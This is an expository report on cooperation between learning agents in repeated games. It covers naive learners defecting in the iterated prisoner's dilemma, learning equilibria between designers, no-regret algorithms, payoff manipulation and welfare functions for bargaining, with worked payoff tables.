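# Cooperation between learning agents in repeated games, and how their designers can agree on cooperative training

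## Why agents that learn separately end up defecting

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of programs that improve by trial and error while other programs do the same. Much of the field deals with teammates that share a goal or with pure opponents, as in chess. In many other situations, the agents' interests conflict only in part. Examples are two companies' negotiating agents, or two shops' pricing programs, that meet repeatedly and adjust to each other. The person or organisation that chooses how an agent learns is its *designer*, and the game that the agents play with each other is the *base game*.

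In many base games, both agents get less than they could have by cooperating, even though each learns exactly as its designer intended. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues observe in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2022) that when two learners each pursue only their own success, the outcome can hurt both, especially where their interests conflict. The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest game that shows this.

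### The prisoner's dilemma and its repeated form

Two players, A and B, choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Cooperating costs a player $c = 1$ and gives the other player $b = 2$. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. That produces the following payoffs, with A's first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

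A and B each get 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. It gives each agent 0, while mutual cooperation gives each 1. Other payoffs would also work, and *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) gives the general conditions. Exploiting a cooperator must yield more than mutual cooperation, which must yield more than mutual defection, which must yield at least as much as being exploited. Mutual cooperation must also yield more than taking turns exploiting each other.

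In the *iterated* prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play repeatedly, so each can react to what the other did before. Each tries to maximise its total reward, usually with later rounds discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. An agent's *policy* is its current rule for choosing actions, and in most experiments it can depend only on the outcome of the last round. Such a memory-one policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. This restriction keeps the game small enough for researchers to calculate the expected reward of any pair of policies exactly.

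The best-known policy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A partner that always defects gets 2 in the first round and 0 in every later round, while a partner that always cooperates gets 1 in every round, which is worth more when $\gamma$ exceeds one half. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, add that tit-for-tat does well with copies of itself and is simple to explain to a partner.

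The folk theorem shows more generally that if players care enough about future rounds, nearly any pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least what it could secure alone can result from some equilibrium of the repeated game. Mutual tit-for-tat and permanent mutual defection are both such equilibria, and the theorem does not determine which of the infinitely many equilibria the players will reach.

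So repetition makes cooperation possible in equilibrium. It does not make learners find it.

### Naive learners

A *learning algorithm* is the procedure that turns an agent's experience into changes in its policy. The most common family is policy gradient, which adjusts a policy's numbers $\theta$, such as the five probabilities above or the weights of a neural network. The agent plays a batch of games and works out, for each number, how much its expected total reward $V$ would rise if that number went up slightly. These slopes make up the gradient. The agent then moves $\theta$ a small step along the gradient and plays the next batch. When it cannot calculate the slopes exactly, it estimates them from play. Updating on these estimates in effect makes an action more likely if better-than-usual reward followed it and less likely otherwise.

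With a second agent present, the reward depends on both policies. A *naive learner* improves its own part as if the other part were fixed. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, write its update as

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta \, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2),$$

where $\delta$ is the step size and $\theta^2$ is whatever the other agent's policy happens to be at the moment. The other agent is just a piece of the environment, like a wall or a slope. If it learns too, that picture is wrong. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, point out that the environment then shifts under each agent as its partner updates, and also that an agent's own actions influence those shifts, because they are part of the experience from which the partner learns.

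Lerer and Peysakhovich tested naive learners under conditions that favour cooperation. Their policy-gradient agents had memory-one policies, so they could learn tit-for-tat or two other policies that can sustain cooperation. Games lasted 20 rounds on average, and each began as if both players had just cooperated. The agents learned to cooperate reliably only when the reward for exploiting a cooperator was so low that cooperating was the better move even in a single round, and the game was therefore no longer a dilemma. Agents need some memory to sustain cooperation, because an agent that cannot recall the last round cannot reward or punish the other player's move. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium when agents have memory, and Lerer and Peysakhovich argue that more starting policies tend to lead to it than to cooperation.

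The naive learners of Foerster and colleagues did no better, averaging −1.98 per round in a game where mutual defection pays −2. Mutual cooperation pays −1, exploiting pays 0 and being exploited pays −3. Every payoff is 2 lower than in the table above, which leaves the gradients unchanged. Other papers change the game itself slightly. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for exploiting and 0 for being exploited, which makes the gain from exploiting a cooperator larger relative to the victim's loss. An average of −1 per round means full cooperation in Foerster and colleagues' game but being exploited every round in the table above, so this report gives each experiment's payoffs with its results from here on.

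### How a learner destroys its partner's reason to cooperate

A stripped-down version of the game shows where the cooperation goes. Let B cooperate at some rate $y$ between 0 and 1. Agent A responds to B, cooperating with probability

$$x = q + r y,$$

where $q$ is the cooperation that A offers regardless and $r$ is A's *reciprocity*, the extent to which its cooperation depends on B's. An agent that always cooperates and one that always defects both have $r = 0$, while tit-for-tat has $r = 1$.

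B receives $b$ for A's cooperation and pays $c$ for its own, so its payoff is $bx - cy = bq + (br - c)y$. The slope of this in $y$ is

$$br - c = 2r - 1.$$

For each extra unit of cooperation, B gives up 1 and gets back $2r$, where $r$ is A's reciprocity. B therefore learns to cooperate if $r$ is above 0.5 and to defect if it is below.

A's payoff is $by - cx = by - c(q + ry)$. As a naive learner, A takes B's rate $y$ as given. Its slope in $q$ is $-c$, and its slope in $r$ is

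$$-cy.$$

This is negative whenever B cooperates at all. The calculation treats B's cooperation rate $y$ as fixed, so reciprocating only lowers A's payoff, by 1 each time A returns B's cooperation. A therefore unlearns reciprocity faster the more B cooperates, even though A's reciprocity is what made B cooperate.

Suppose A starts with $q = 0$ and $r = 0.8$, B starts at $y = 0.5$, and both take naive steps of size 0.1 at the same time, with no value allowed below 0 or above 1. The arithmetic gives:

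| Step | A's reciprocity $r$ | B's cooperation $y$ | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.03 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 1.01 | −0.37 |
| 14 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| 17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For the first few steps, B responds to A's reciprocity by cooperating more, and A's payoff rises. Then $r$ falls below 0.5, B's slope changes sign, and B gradually stops cooperating. Each cut in $r$ raised A's payoff against B's policy at that step, so A never made an error by its own standard.

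If A instead does not learn and keeps $r$ at 0.8, B's slope stays at 0.6 and B reaches full cooperation on the ninth step. From then on, A earns 1.2 a round and B earns 0.6. A's payoff is then higher than at any point on the path above, where it peaks at about 1.11 before collapsing. A can reach this higher payoff while caring only about its own reward. When A learns, it misses this payoff because its gradient leaves out the effect of its own policy on what B learns. LOLA, the learning algorithm that Foerster and colleagues propose, adds that effect to the gradient.

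### When both agents reciprocate

Only A reciprocates in this example, which simplifies the arithmetic but might make the conclusion seem to depend on that simplification. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, work out the case in which both agents reciprocate. Each agent has one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and another, called forgiveness, of cooperating after its partner defected. Reciprocity is the first probability minus the second. The threshold is the same as in the example, so an agent's slope in both probabilities is positive if its *partner's* reciprocity exceeds $c/b$ and negative if it falls short.

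This explains why random starting policies lead to defection. A random policy is as likely to have negative reciprocity as positive, so the average reciprocity is zero, far below the threshold. Wolfe and Plotkin calculate that when $c/b$ is one half, every policy, including tit-for-tat, gains against a population of random policies by lowering both probabilities.

If the agents start near tit-for-tat, the slopes are positive at first, but the agents also become more forgiving, which lowers their reciprocity until it reaches exactly $c/b$. The resulting policy is *generous tit-for-tat*, which always returns cooperation and here forgives about half of all defections. Its payoff is almost as high as that of full cooperation, but it is precarious, because at this level of reciprocity a partner's payoff no longer depends on what the partner does. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that a population of agents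 with equal learning rates never returns to generous tit-for-tat after a slight increase in forgiveness, and in their simulations the population went on to full defection.

Agents that learn separately don't always end up defecting. When Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents, each learning from its average payoff against all the others, equal learning rates led to defection but widely varying rates led to generous tit-for-tat. Slow learners that happened to start with high reciprocity kept it while the fast learners moved to defection, and enough of these slow learners remained to make cooperation worthwhile again. None of the agents took account of how the others learn, so agents can sometimes reach cooperation even when they ignore their influence on other learners. Defection does seem hard for a pair to escape, though. Random noise in the updates also restored cooperation in a population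 with equal rates, but an isolated pair of noisy learners still ended in mutual defection. Some other kinds of reinforcement learner do cooperate in pairs. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* describes players that kept cooperating by repeating a move that had gone well and switching after one that had not, though defection prevailed when they became short-sighted or disregarded their experience.

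### From two moves to many

The prisoner's dilemma has two labelled options, but in most real interactions an agent has to discover a whole course of action that amounts to cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich devised the Coin Game to model this. Two players, red and blue, move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player gets 1 point for taking a coin of either colour, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Leaving the other's coin alone therefore means giving up 1 point to spare the other player a loss of 2, the same amounts as in the table at the start. If both players take every coin they can, each has an expected score of 0.

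Lerer and Peysakhovich ran the Coin Game training 100 times on a five-by-five grid. Agents that learned from their own points came to take coins of every colour, and a pair of them averaged 2 points each per test game. Agents that learned from the sum of both players' points took only their own colour and averaged 68 each. However, selfish agents can exploit agents trained on the sum. When the two kinds played each other, the cooperator averaged −56 and the selfish agent 109. Later papers change the board and the length of play, so Coin Game scores, like prisoner's dilemma scores, can't be compared directly across papers. Lee and colleagues, for instance, use a three-by-three grid with two coins on it at a time and episodes of 16 steps.

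Large language models can also learn to defect, even though they start with norms picked up from human text and later training, unlike the learners discussed so far, which started from nothing. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained open models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, using ordinary reinforcement learning on each agent's own reward. In a prisoner's dilemma disguised by renaming the moves A and B, every model's payoff began above that of greedy play and drifted down to it. In a bargaining game, two agents exchanged messages and then proposed how to divide some coins, which one of them valued ten times as highly as the other. They learned to tell each other honestly who valued the coins more, but then each proposed to take them all. Piche and colleagues stress that greed need not be a training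 target, and it was not one in these runs. It is enough that each agent undergoes standard training on its own objective, which is what a designer would do by default.

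## The choice of a learning algorithm as a game between designers

A designer who trains an agent on its own reward has chosen a learning algorithm, even if only by default, and the value of that choice depends on the other designer's algorithm. *Efficient learning equilibrium* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2004) therefore treats the choice as a move in a game between designers. Brafman and Tennenholtz point out that earlier research on learning in games usually gave all players the same algorithm. That makes sense for a model of people, who are built alike, but separate designers have no particular reason to choose the same algorithm.

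### The learning game

Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, set this up as follows. Two designers submit learning algorithms $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ at the same time, before the agents meet. Each algorithm is a function from the history so far (states, actions and rewards) to the policy that the agent uses next. This is a broad class. It contains naive learners, algorithms that watch their partner for signs of cheating, and fixed policies that ignore the history. The payoff to designer $i$ is the long-run average of its agent's reward $R_i$:

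$$V_i(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)=\liminf_{T\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_i^t\right].$$

The limit inferior is, roughly, the lowest level to which the running average keeps returning, so the payoff is well defined even if the agents cycle forever and the average never settles. This game between designers is the *learning game*. A *learning equilibrium* is a pair of algorithms from which neither designer gains by switching alone:

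$$V_1(\sigma_1',\sigma_2)\le V_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)\quad\text{and}\quad V_2(\sigma_1,\sigma_2')\le V_2(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$$

for every alternative $\sigma_1'$ and $\sigma_2'$. Clifton and Riché apply this to one base game at a time. Brafman and Tennenholtz require more: the inequalities must hold for every payoff table in some class, because their agents start out not knowing which game they are in.

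### Why reaching a Nash equilibrium of the base game is not enough

A common test of a learning algorithm is whether two copies of it converge to a Nash equilibrium of the base game. But such an equilibrium only rules out gains from changing one agent's strategy while the other's stays fixed. A designer who switches algorithms also changes the experience from which the other agent learns, so the other agent may learn a different strategy.

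Schipper (2021), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, gives an example that needs only two actions per player (A's payoff comes first):

| | B plays Left | B plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays Top** | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| **A plays Bottom** | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Top gives A a higher payoff than Bottom whatever B does, and B's best reply to Top is Right. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore Top and Right, where each gets 13. Suppose that B's algorithm reaches equilibrium in every game when its partner uses the same algorithm, and that it is *uncoupled*, meaning that it takes no account of A's payoffs. A's designer can deploy an agent that learns as if its payoffs from Bottom were 17 and 14. With those imaginary payoffs, Bottom is A's better action, and B's best reply to Bottom is Left. Because B's algorithm ignores A's payoffs, B's agent learns just as it would if they were real,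 and settles on Left. A then gets 15 and B gets 7, instead of 13 each.

Schipper concludes that no uncoupled algorithm can both converge to a Nash equilibrium in all finite games and be an equilibrium choice in the learning game. Payoffs in his learning game are averaged over the whole class of base games. On that average, a designer who deviates from such an algorithm can secure at least its *Stackelberg value*, the most a player can get by committing in advance to a strategy, possibly a random one, and letting the other player respond as well as it can. In the table, A's Stackelberg value is 15.5, because B still prefers Left if A plays Top just under half the time.

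### A two-by-two game between designers

The prisoner's dilemma raises a different difficulty. Take Foerster and colleagues' payoffs again: −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 and −3 when one agent exploits the other. Let each designer choose between a naive learner and a conditional cooperator, which learns to cooperate but defects once it detects that its partner is not doing the same. Two naive learners end up at −2 each and two conditional cooperators at −1 each. In a mixed pair, the naive learner exploits the cooperator for a while before the cooperator reacts, and then both defect. If this early exploitation shifts the average payoffs by $e$, the designers face this game:

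| | Designer 2: cooperative | Designer 2: naive |
|---|---|---|
| **Designer 1: cooperative** | −1, −1 | −2 − e, −2 + e |
| **Designer 1: naive** | −2 + e, −2 − e | −2, −2 |

Suppose designer 1 thinks that designer 2 will pick the cooperative algorithm with probability $p$. Its expected payoffs are

$$\text{cooperative: } -p+(1-p)(-2-e)=-2-e+p(1+e),$$
$$\text{naive: } p(-2+e)+(1-p)(-2)=-2+pe.$$

The difference is $p-e$, so the cooperative algorithm is better exactly when $p>e$. With $e=0.05$, a 6% chance that the other designer will cooperate is enough.

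Cooperation is easier to reach in this game than in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always the better move. As long as $e$ is below 1, each designer wants to match the other's choice, so both pairs on the diagonal are equilibria. The designers still have a coordination problem, because if each expects the other to choose the naive algorithm, both will choose it and get −2. If exploitation is so profitable that $e$ exceeds 1, the naive algorithm is better against either choice, just as defecting is in the prisoner's dilemma.

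The size of $e$ depends mostly on how long the agents play. Suppose the cooperator takes $k$ rounds to react in a deployment of $T$ rounds. In each of those $k$ rounds, it loses 1 compared with mutual defection, while the naive learner gains 2. The two shifts are therefore not quite equal, and the same calculation gives a threshold of $k/(T-k)$. If $k$ is 100, the required probability is about 3% for a deployment of 4,000 rounds and 33% for one of 400. At 200 rounds it reaches 100%, so cooperation is never the strictly better choice. In a 4,000-step experiment, Clifton and Riché tested their own conditional cooperator, learning tit-for-tat, against an algorithm built to exploit it. The payoffs in the equilibrium between the designers were −1.23 and −1.08, somewhat short of −1 each, though with longer play every pairing reached mutual cooperation.

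When the payoff is the long-run average, any finite period of exploitation has no effect on it, and $e$ is zero. This simplifies proofs but can leave out payoffs that designers care about. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026), two firms choose how fast their pricing algorithms learn. The algorithms reach the same competitive prices at any speed, so all speeds would be equally good under a long-run average. The choice matters only because the firms discount future profit. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reports a related effect for firms that choose their learners' settings. Scoring the finished policies instead of the profits made while learning left the equilibrium learning rate at 0.22 but greatly changed the other two settings.

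The table also assumes that the naive learner never learns to cooperate. A partner that keeps reciprocating can sometimes teach it to, as in the earlier calculation with a fixed reciprocity of 0.8. When this happens, the mixed pair does better than the table indicates, and the cooperative algorithm is safer to choose.

### Efficient learning equilibrium

Brafman and Tennenholtz ask whether learning equilibria exist at all when the agents start without knowing the payoffs, and whether agents can reach them in a reasonable time. They call a pair of algorithms an *efficient learning equilibrium* if it meets these conditions in every game of the class:

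- If both agents follow their algorithms, each soon averages at least what it would get in some Nash equilibrium of the base game, up to a small error $\varepsilon$.
- If one agent deviates at any point, it soon finds that its average is at most $\varepsilon$ higher than if it had complied, except with a small probability $\delta$.

"Soon" means within a number of rounds that is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the number of actions $k$. The bound is needed because a punishment that takes exponentially long to take effect would not deter anyone in practice.

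Such a pair always exists under *perfect monitoring*, where each agent sees both agents' actions and payoffs after every round. The proof constructs one. Agent 1 first plays each of its $k$ actions $k$ times in a row while agent 2 cycles through its own $k$ actions, so after $k^2$ rounds they have tried every pair of actions and both know the full payoff table. They then compute a Nash equilibrium of the base game and play it from then on. If there are several, a rule built into both algorithms picks one.

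If an agent refuses to explore, its partner has to punish it without knowing the payoffs. The punisher acts as if its own reward were the maximum possible payoff minus the deviator's payoff. It assumes that the deviator gets nothing for any pair of actions it has not yet seen. It then plays the strategy that would hold the deviator's payoff lowest if these guesses were right, and corrects its table of payoffs whenever it sees a new pair. It can guess wrong at most once for each pair, so at most $k^2$ times in total. When play stays within known pairs, the punishment works as calculated. The deviator is therefore soon held to about its *maximin value*, the most it can guarantee itself against a hostile partner. It gets at least that much in any Nash equilibrium, so refusing to explore gains it nothing.

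In the prisoner's dilemma, this algorithm explores for four rounds, computes the only Nash equilibrium, and then defects forever. It satisfies every condition, but both designers get −2. Efficiency here means quickly reaching the equilibrium payoff of a single round, however poor that payoff is.

The Pareto version of the concept raises the benchmark to the highest possible *sum* of payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that it too always exists under perfect monitoring, but their proof requires side payments, meaning money that one agent transfers to the other as part of its strategy. Side payments are needed because the pair of actions with the highest sum may leave one agent below its maximin value. If the best total comes from payoffs of 10 and 0, and the second agent can secure 2 on its own, the first agent can't keep it there with threats but can do so by transferring 3. The prisoner's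 dilemma doesn't require transfers, since mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and either can hold the other to −2 by defecting. For repeated symmetric games more generally, *Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (Jacq, Perolat and colleagues, 2019) proves that an algorithm that converges to tit-for-tat behaviour is a learning equilibrium.

So both good and bad learning equilibria exist, and the equilibrium condition does not select for the good ones. Brafman and Tennenholtz note that any Nash equilibrium of the base game can serve as the target of an efficient learning equilibrium. Their agents reach the same Nash equilibrium only because both use the same selection rule, which the designers must have agreed on beforehand.

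### When agents cannot see each other's payoffs

The existence result breaks down if each agent sees the other's actions but only its own payoffs, which is what Brafman and Tennenholtz call imperfect monitoring. Their counterexample uses two games that look identical to agent 1:

| | Game 1: Left | Game 1: Right | Game 2: Left | Game 2: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 0 | 0, 100 | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
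| **Bottom** | 5, −100 | 1, 500 | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

Agent 1 picks the row, and its payoffs are the same in both games. In game 1, agent 2 always prefers Right, so the only equilibrium is Bottom and Right, which gives agent 1 a payoff of 1 and agent 2 a payoff of 500. In game 2, agent 2 always prefers Left, and the only equilibrium is Top and Left, with payoffs of 6 and 9. An efficient learning equilibrium would have to lead to the correct outcome in each game. But in game 2, agent 2 can behave exactly as it would in game 1. Agent 1 cannot tell the difference and learns to play Bottom. Agent 2 then gets 10 instead of 9, and agent 1 gets 1 instead of 6.

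The agent in Schipper's example also gained by learning as if it had other payoffs. The Pareto version fails under imperfect monitoring too, and relaxing the equilibrium requirement does not always help. *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (2024) measures how much an agent can gain by deviating from its algorithm, and calls the algorithm *c-rational* if a ratio based on this gain never exceeds $c$. When $c=1$, the agent never gains by deviating. Without perfect monitoring, some games have no c-rational algorithm.

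Private knowledge can also give one designer a lasting advantage. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies learning games in which one designer knows the base game and the other has only an unreliable signal about it. There is always an equilibrium in which the informed designer gets its Stackelberg value. But for some sets of possible games, no equilibrium gives the less informed designer the Stackelberg value it could expect with full knowledge, no matter how long the agents play. Either its agent never learns enough about the game, or the informed designer would switch to a less revealing algorithm if that agent used what it learned. When neither designer knows the game fully, the one with the worse signal can sometimes do better than the other.

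Efficient learning equilibria are easier to find in some classes of games than in others. If both agents always receive the same payoff, they can play at random for a while and then each repeat the action that first gave the best result. Brafman and Tennenholtz show that this is an efficient learning equilibrium even if the agents see only their own actions and payoffs. There are also positive results for competitors. *Robust Learning Equilibrium*, by Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, studies repeated first-price auctions in which bidders know only their own valuations and see only the winning bid and how many bidders made it. It presents a family of bidding algorithms that form a learning equilibrium, which survives any finite period of mistakes by the bidders or false reports from the auction system.

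### No-regret algorithms as strategic choices

Brafman and Tennenholtz wrote their algorithms to be in equilibrium. Designers more often pick a standard algorithm with a guarantee about its performance, and the most studied guarantee concerns *regret*. An agent's regret after $T$ rounds is the extra reward it would have earned by altering its past actions $a_t$ according to some rule $f$, with the other agent's actions $b_t$ left as they were:

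$$\text{Regret}(T)=\max_{f\in\Phi}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(f(a_t),b_t)-u(a_t,b_t)\big].$$

If the set $\Phi$ contains only rules that replace every action with one fixed action, the regret is called *external* regret. *Swap* regret allows finer changes, such as replacing Left with Right wherever it occurred and keeping every other action. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that regret grows more slowly than $T$ against any opponent, so regret per round goes to zero.

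*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes the kind of equilibrium that corresponds to each kind of guarantee. If two agents have no swap regret, their average play approaches the set of *correlated equilibria* over time. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over pairs of actions. Imagine that a shared device, such as a traffic light, draws a pair from this distribution and signals to each agent its own action. Neither agent gains by responding to any signal with a different action, as long as the other follows its signals. If the agents have no external regret, their average play approaches the larger set of *coarse* correlated equilibria, in which neither agent gains by ignoring its signals and always playing the same action. Both sets contain all the Nash equilibria.

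These sets are often large, and the agents can reach any member. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, prove that for every equilibrium of the type that matches the two guarantees, some pair of algorithms converges to it, and each algorithm keeps its guarantee against all other opponents. The two algorithms follow a common schedule of actions that averages out to the target equilibrium. Each tracks its own regret relative to the schedule and, after enough violations, switches to an ordinary no-regret algorithm. Designers can therefore score the equilibria, for instance by total payoff or by the lower of the two payoffs, and choose algorithms that converge to the one that scores highest, provided it is unique.

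In the battle of the sexes, both agents want to choose the same action, but each prefers a different one. *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (Xu, Yachbes and Zhang, 2024) simulates a version in which agreeing on A gives payoffs of 1 and 0.1, agreeing on B gives 0.1 and 1, and disagreeing gives both agents 0. When a standard no-regret algorithm played a no-swap-regret algorithm that learned about half as fast, the faster learner averaged 0.70 and the slower one 0.36. With equal learning speeds, the payoffs were 0.53 and 0.55. So speed had decided whose preferred action they chose more often, and the no-swap-regret algorithm's stronger guarantee had not helped it. A pair of Brown and colleagues' algorithms could instead alternate between A and B, averaging 0.55 each regardless of speed.

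A designer may want to switch to another algorithm even if the current one reaches an equilibrium. Against a no-swap-regret learner, a designer can always get about its Stackelberg value by deploying a fixed strategy, and can do no better. Brown and colleagues deduce that, setting aside certain ties, some pair of no-swap-regret algorithms is a learning equilibrium only if a single correlated equilibrium gives both designers their Stackelberg values. In the battle of the sexes, each designer's Stackelberg value is 1, but no outcome gives 1 to both. Each would rather deploy an agent that always plays its favourite action, and if both do so, both get nothing. Brown and colleagues also prove that, in almost all games without a Nash equilibrium in non-random strategies, no pair of no-swap-regret algorithms is stable.

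In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, no-regret play is stable but leads to a bad outcome. With Foerster and colleagues' payoffs, an agent always gets exactly 1 less by cooperating than by defecting, so its external regret equals the number of times it has cooperated. To keep its regret low, it must almost never cooperate. Mutual defection is the only coarse correlated equilibrium, so there is no better equilibrium to select. Xu and colleagues saw this in simulation, where every pairing of their two learning algorithms averaged 0.11 per agent in a game that gives each agent 0.9 for mutual cooperation.

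The problem is that the definition of regret treats the partner's moves as "left as they were" when the agent's moves change. Brafman and Tennenholtz object to this with the example of a partner that cooperates forever if the agent's first move is cooperative and defects forever otherwise. If the agent has cooperated, defecting throughout looks better in hindsight because the partner's cooperation is held fixed, although defecting from the start would have prevented that cooperation. No-regret learners of this kind ignore how the partner would react to a move, whereas the gradient used by naive learners in the iterated game accounts for the reaction of the partner's current policy. A designer who wants cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma has to give up the no-regret guarantee for single moves.

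### Manipulating one's own agent

Even if both designers have settled on the same algorithm, each must still tell its agent what to aim for. Kolumbus and Nisan, in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2022), study users who rely on no-regret agents, as advertisers do when they enter their valuations into a bidding tool. Each user reports some payoff parameters to its own agent, and the agents then play the game defined by those reports. Honest reporting may not be best for a user, even though the agent acts on the user's behalf, because the report also affects how that agent behaves, and so what the other agent learns.

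In one example, the row player has an action that is better whatever the column player does, and honest reports give it a payoff of 2. If it reports 5 instead of 1 for one of its payoffs, its agent sometimes plays the other action. The column player's agent adapts, and the row player's true payoff rises to 3. When the column player manipulates its agent too, the payoffs approach 3 and 4, and both players are better off than if both had reported honestly.

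Both firms can also end up worse off when each manipulates its own agent. Kolumbus and Nisan consider two firms that choose how much to produce, where the price is 1 minus total output and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both firms report their true costs to their agents, each agent produces 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36. If one firm instead reports a cost of 3/8, its agent produces more, the rival's agent learns to produce less, and the firm's profit rises to 1/32. But the rival can also misreport its cost, and in equilibrium both firms report 2/5 and earn only 1/50 each.

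The prisoner's dilemma falls under the second case. Two designers with no-regret agents could reach mutual cooperation by both reporting that cooperation is the better action. But each designer could then raise its own payoff from −1 to 0 by reporting truthfully. The designers' choice of reports is itself a prisoner's dilemma, because neither report depends on what the other agent does.

Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, use a distorted report to prove a general limit. They consider agents that observe only their own actions and payoffs. Such agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if both follow a suitable algorithm. In the algorithm they examine, a content agent nearly always repeats its last action. If its payoff changes, it usually becomes discontent and acts at random until it settles again, which is more likely when its payoff is higher. If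 an outcome gives the agents payoffs $u_1$ and $u_2$ between 0 and 1, the chance that two discontent agents both settle on it is proportional to $\epsilon^{\,2-(u_1+u_2)}$ for a small number $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the agents spend almost all their time at the outcome with the highest total payoff.

Take a prisoner's dilemma that pays 0.5 each for mutual cooperation, 0.2 each for mutual defection, and 0.8 and 0 when one agent exploits the other. Designer 1 keeps the agreed algorithm but distorts the payoffs on their way to its agent, so that 0.8 arrives as 0.9, 0.5 as 0.02, 0.2 as 0.01, and 0 as 0. The agents now maximise the following sums:

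| Outcome | Distorted payoff 1 + payoff 2 | Designer 1's true payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.52 | 0.5 |
| Only agent 2 defects | 0 + 0.8 = 0.80 | 0 |
| Only agent 1 defects | 0.9 + 0 = 0.90 | 0.8 |
| Both defect | 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21 | 0.2 |

The agents settle where agent 1 exploits agent 2, and designer 1 gets 0.8 instead of 0.5. Agent 2 cannot detect the distortion from its own payoffs. The proof assumes only that the algorithm maximises the sum of payoffs and that each agent uses only its own actions and payoffs. Shah and Marden conclude that no algorithm of this kind can both reach the highest total payoff in all the games they consider and leave every designer content to use it. An agreement to maximise total payoff can hold only if the agents have some other source of information about each other and the designers agree on whose payoffs count and in what units.

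## Agreeing on what the agents should jointly aim for

Two designers who both want cooperation still have to agree on what counts as cooperating. This is easy in the prisoner's dilemma, where one action is called "cooperate" and any reasonable standard favours both agents choosing it. Most games have no such action, so Clifton and Riché's learning tit-for-tat defines defection using a *welfare function*, a rule supplied by the designer that scores each pair of payoffs. The agent learns the pair of policies with the highest score and treats any departure from the partner's policy in that pair as defection. If the two designers supply different welfare functions, the same behaviour can count as cooperation under one and defection under the other.

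### Three ways to score a pair of payoffs

Suppose agents A and B each choose between two projects. If both choose X, A gets 6 and B gets 1. If both choose Y, each gets 3. If they choose differently, both get 0. X and Y are both *Pareto-optimal*, meaning no alternative is better for one agent without being worse for the other. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call this kind of game a *bargaining problem* because it has several Pareto-optimal equilibria and the designers prefer different ones.

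The payoffs that the agents get when bargaining fails, here (0, 0), are the *disagreement point* $(d_A, d_B)$. If $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the agents' expected payoffs, the three most common welfare functions are

$$w_{\text{util}}=V_A+V_B,\qquad w_{\text{Nash}}=(V_A-d_A)(V_B-d_B),\qquad w_{\text{egal}}=\min\{V_A-d_A,\;V_B-d_B\},$$

where the egalitarian function compares only Pareto-optimal outcomes. They score the two projects as follows:

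| | X (6, 1) | Y (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian (sum)** | 7 | 6 |
| **Nash (product)** | 6 | 9 |
| **Egalitarian (minimum)** | 1 | 3 |

The sum is higher under X, while the product and the minimum are higher under Y. In a repeated game the agents can also alternate between X and Y, and then each function gives a different target. If the agents choose X in a share $p$ of rounds, A averages $3+3p$ and B averages $3-2p$. The sum is highest at $p=1$, the minimum is highest at $p=0$, and the product, $9+3p-6p^2$, is highest at $p=1/4$, where A averages 3.75 and B averages 2.5.

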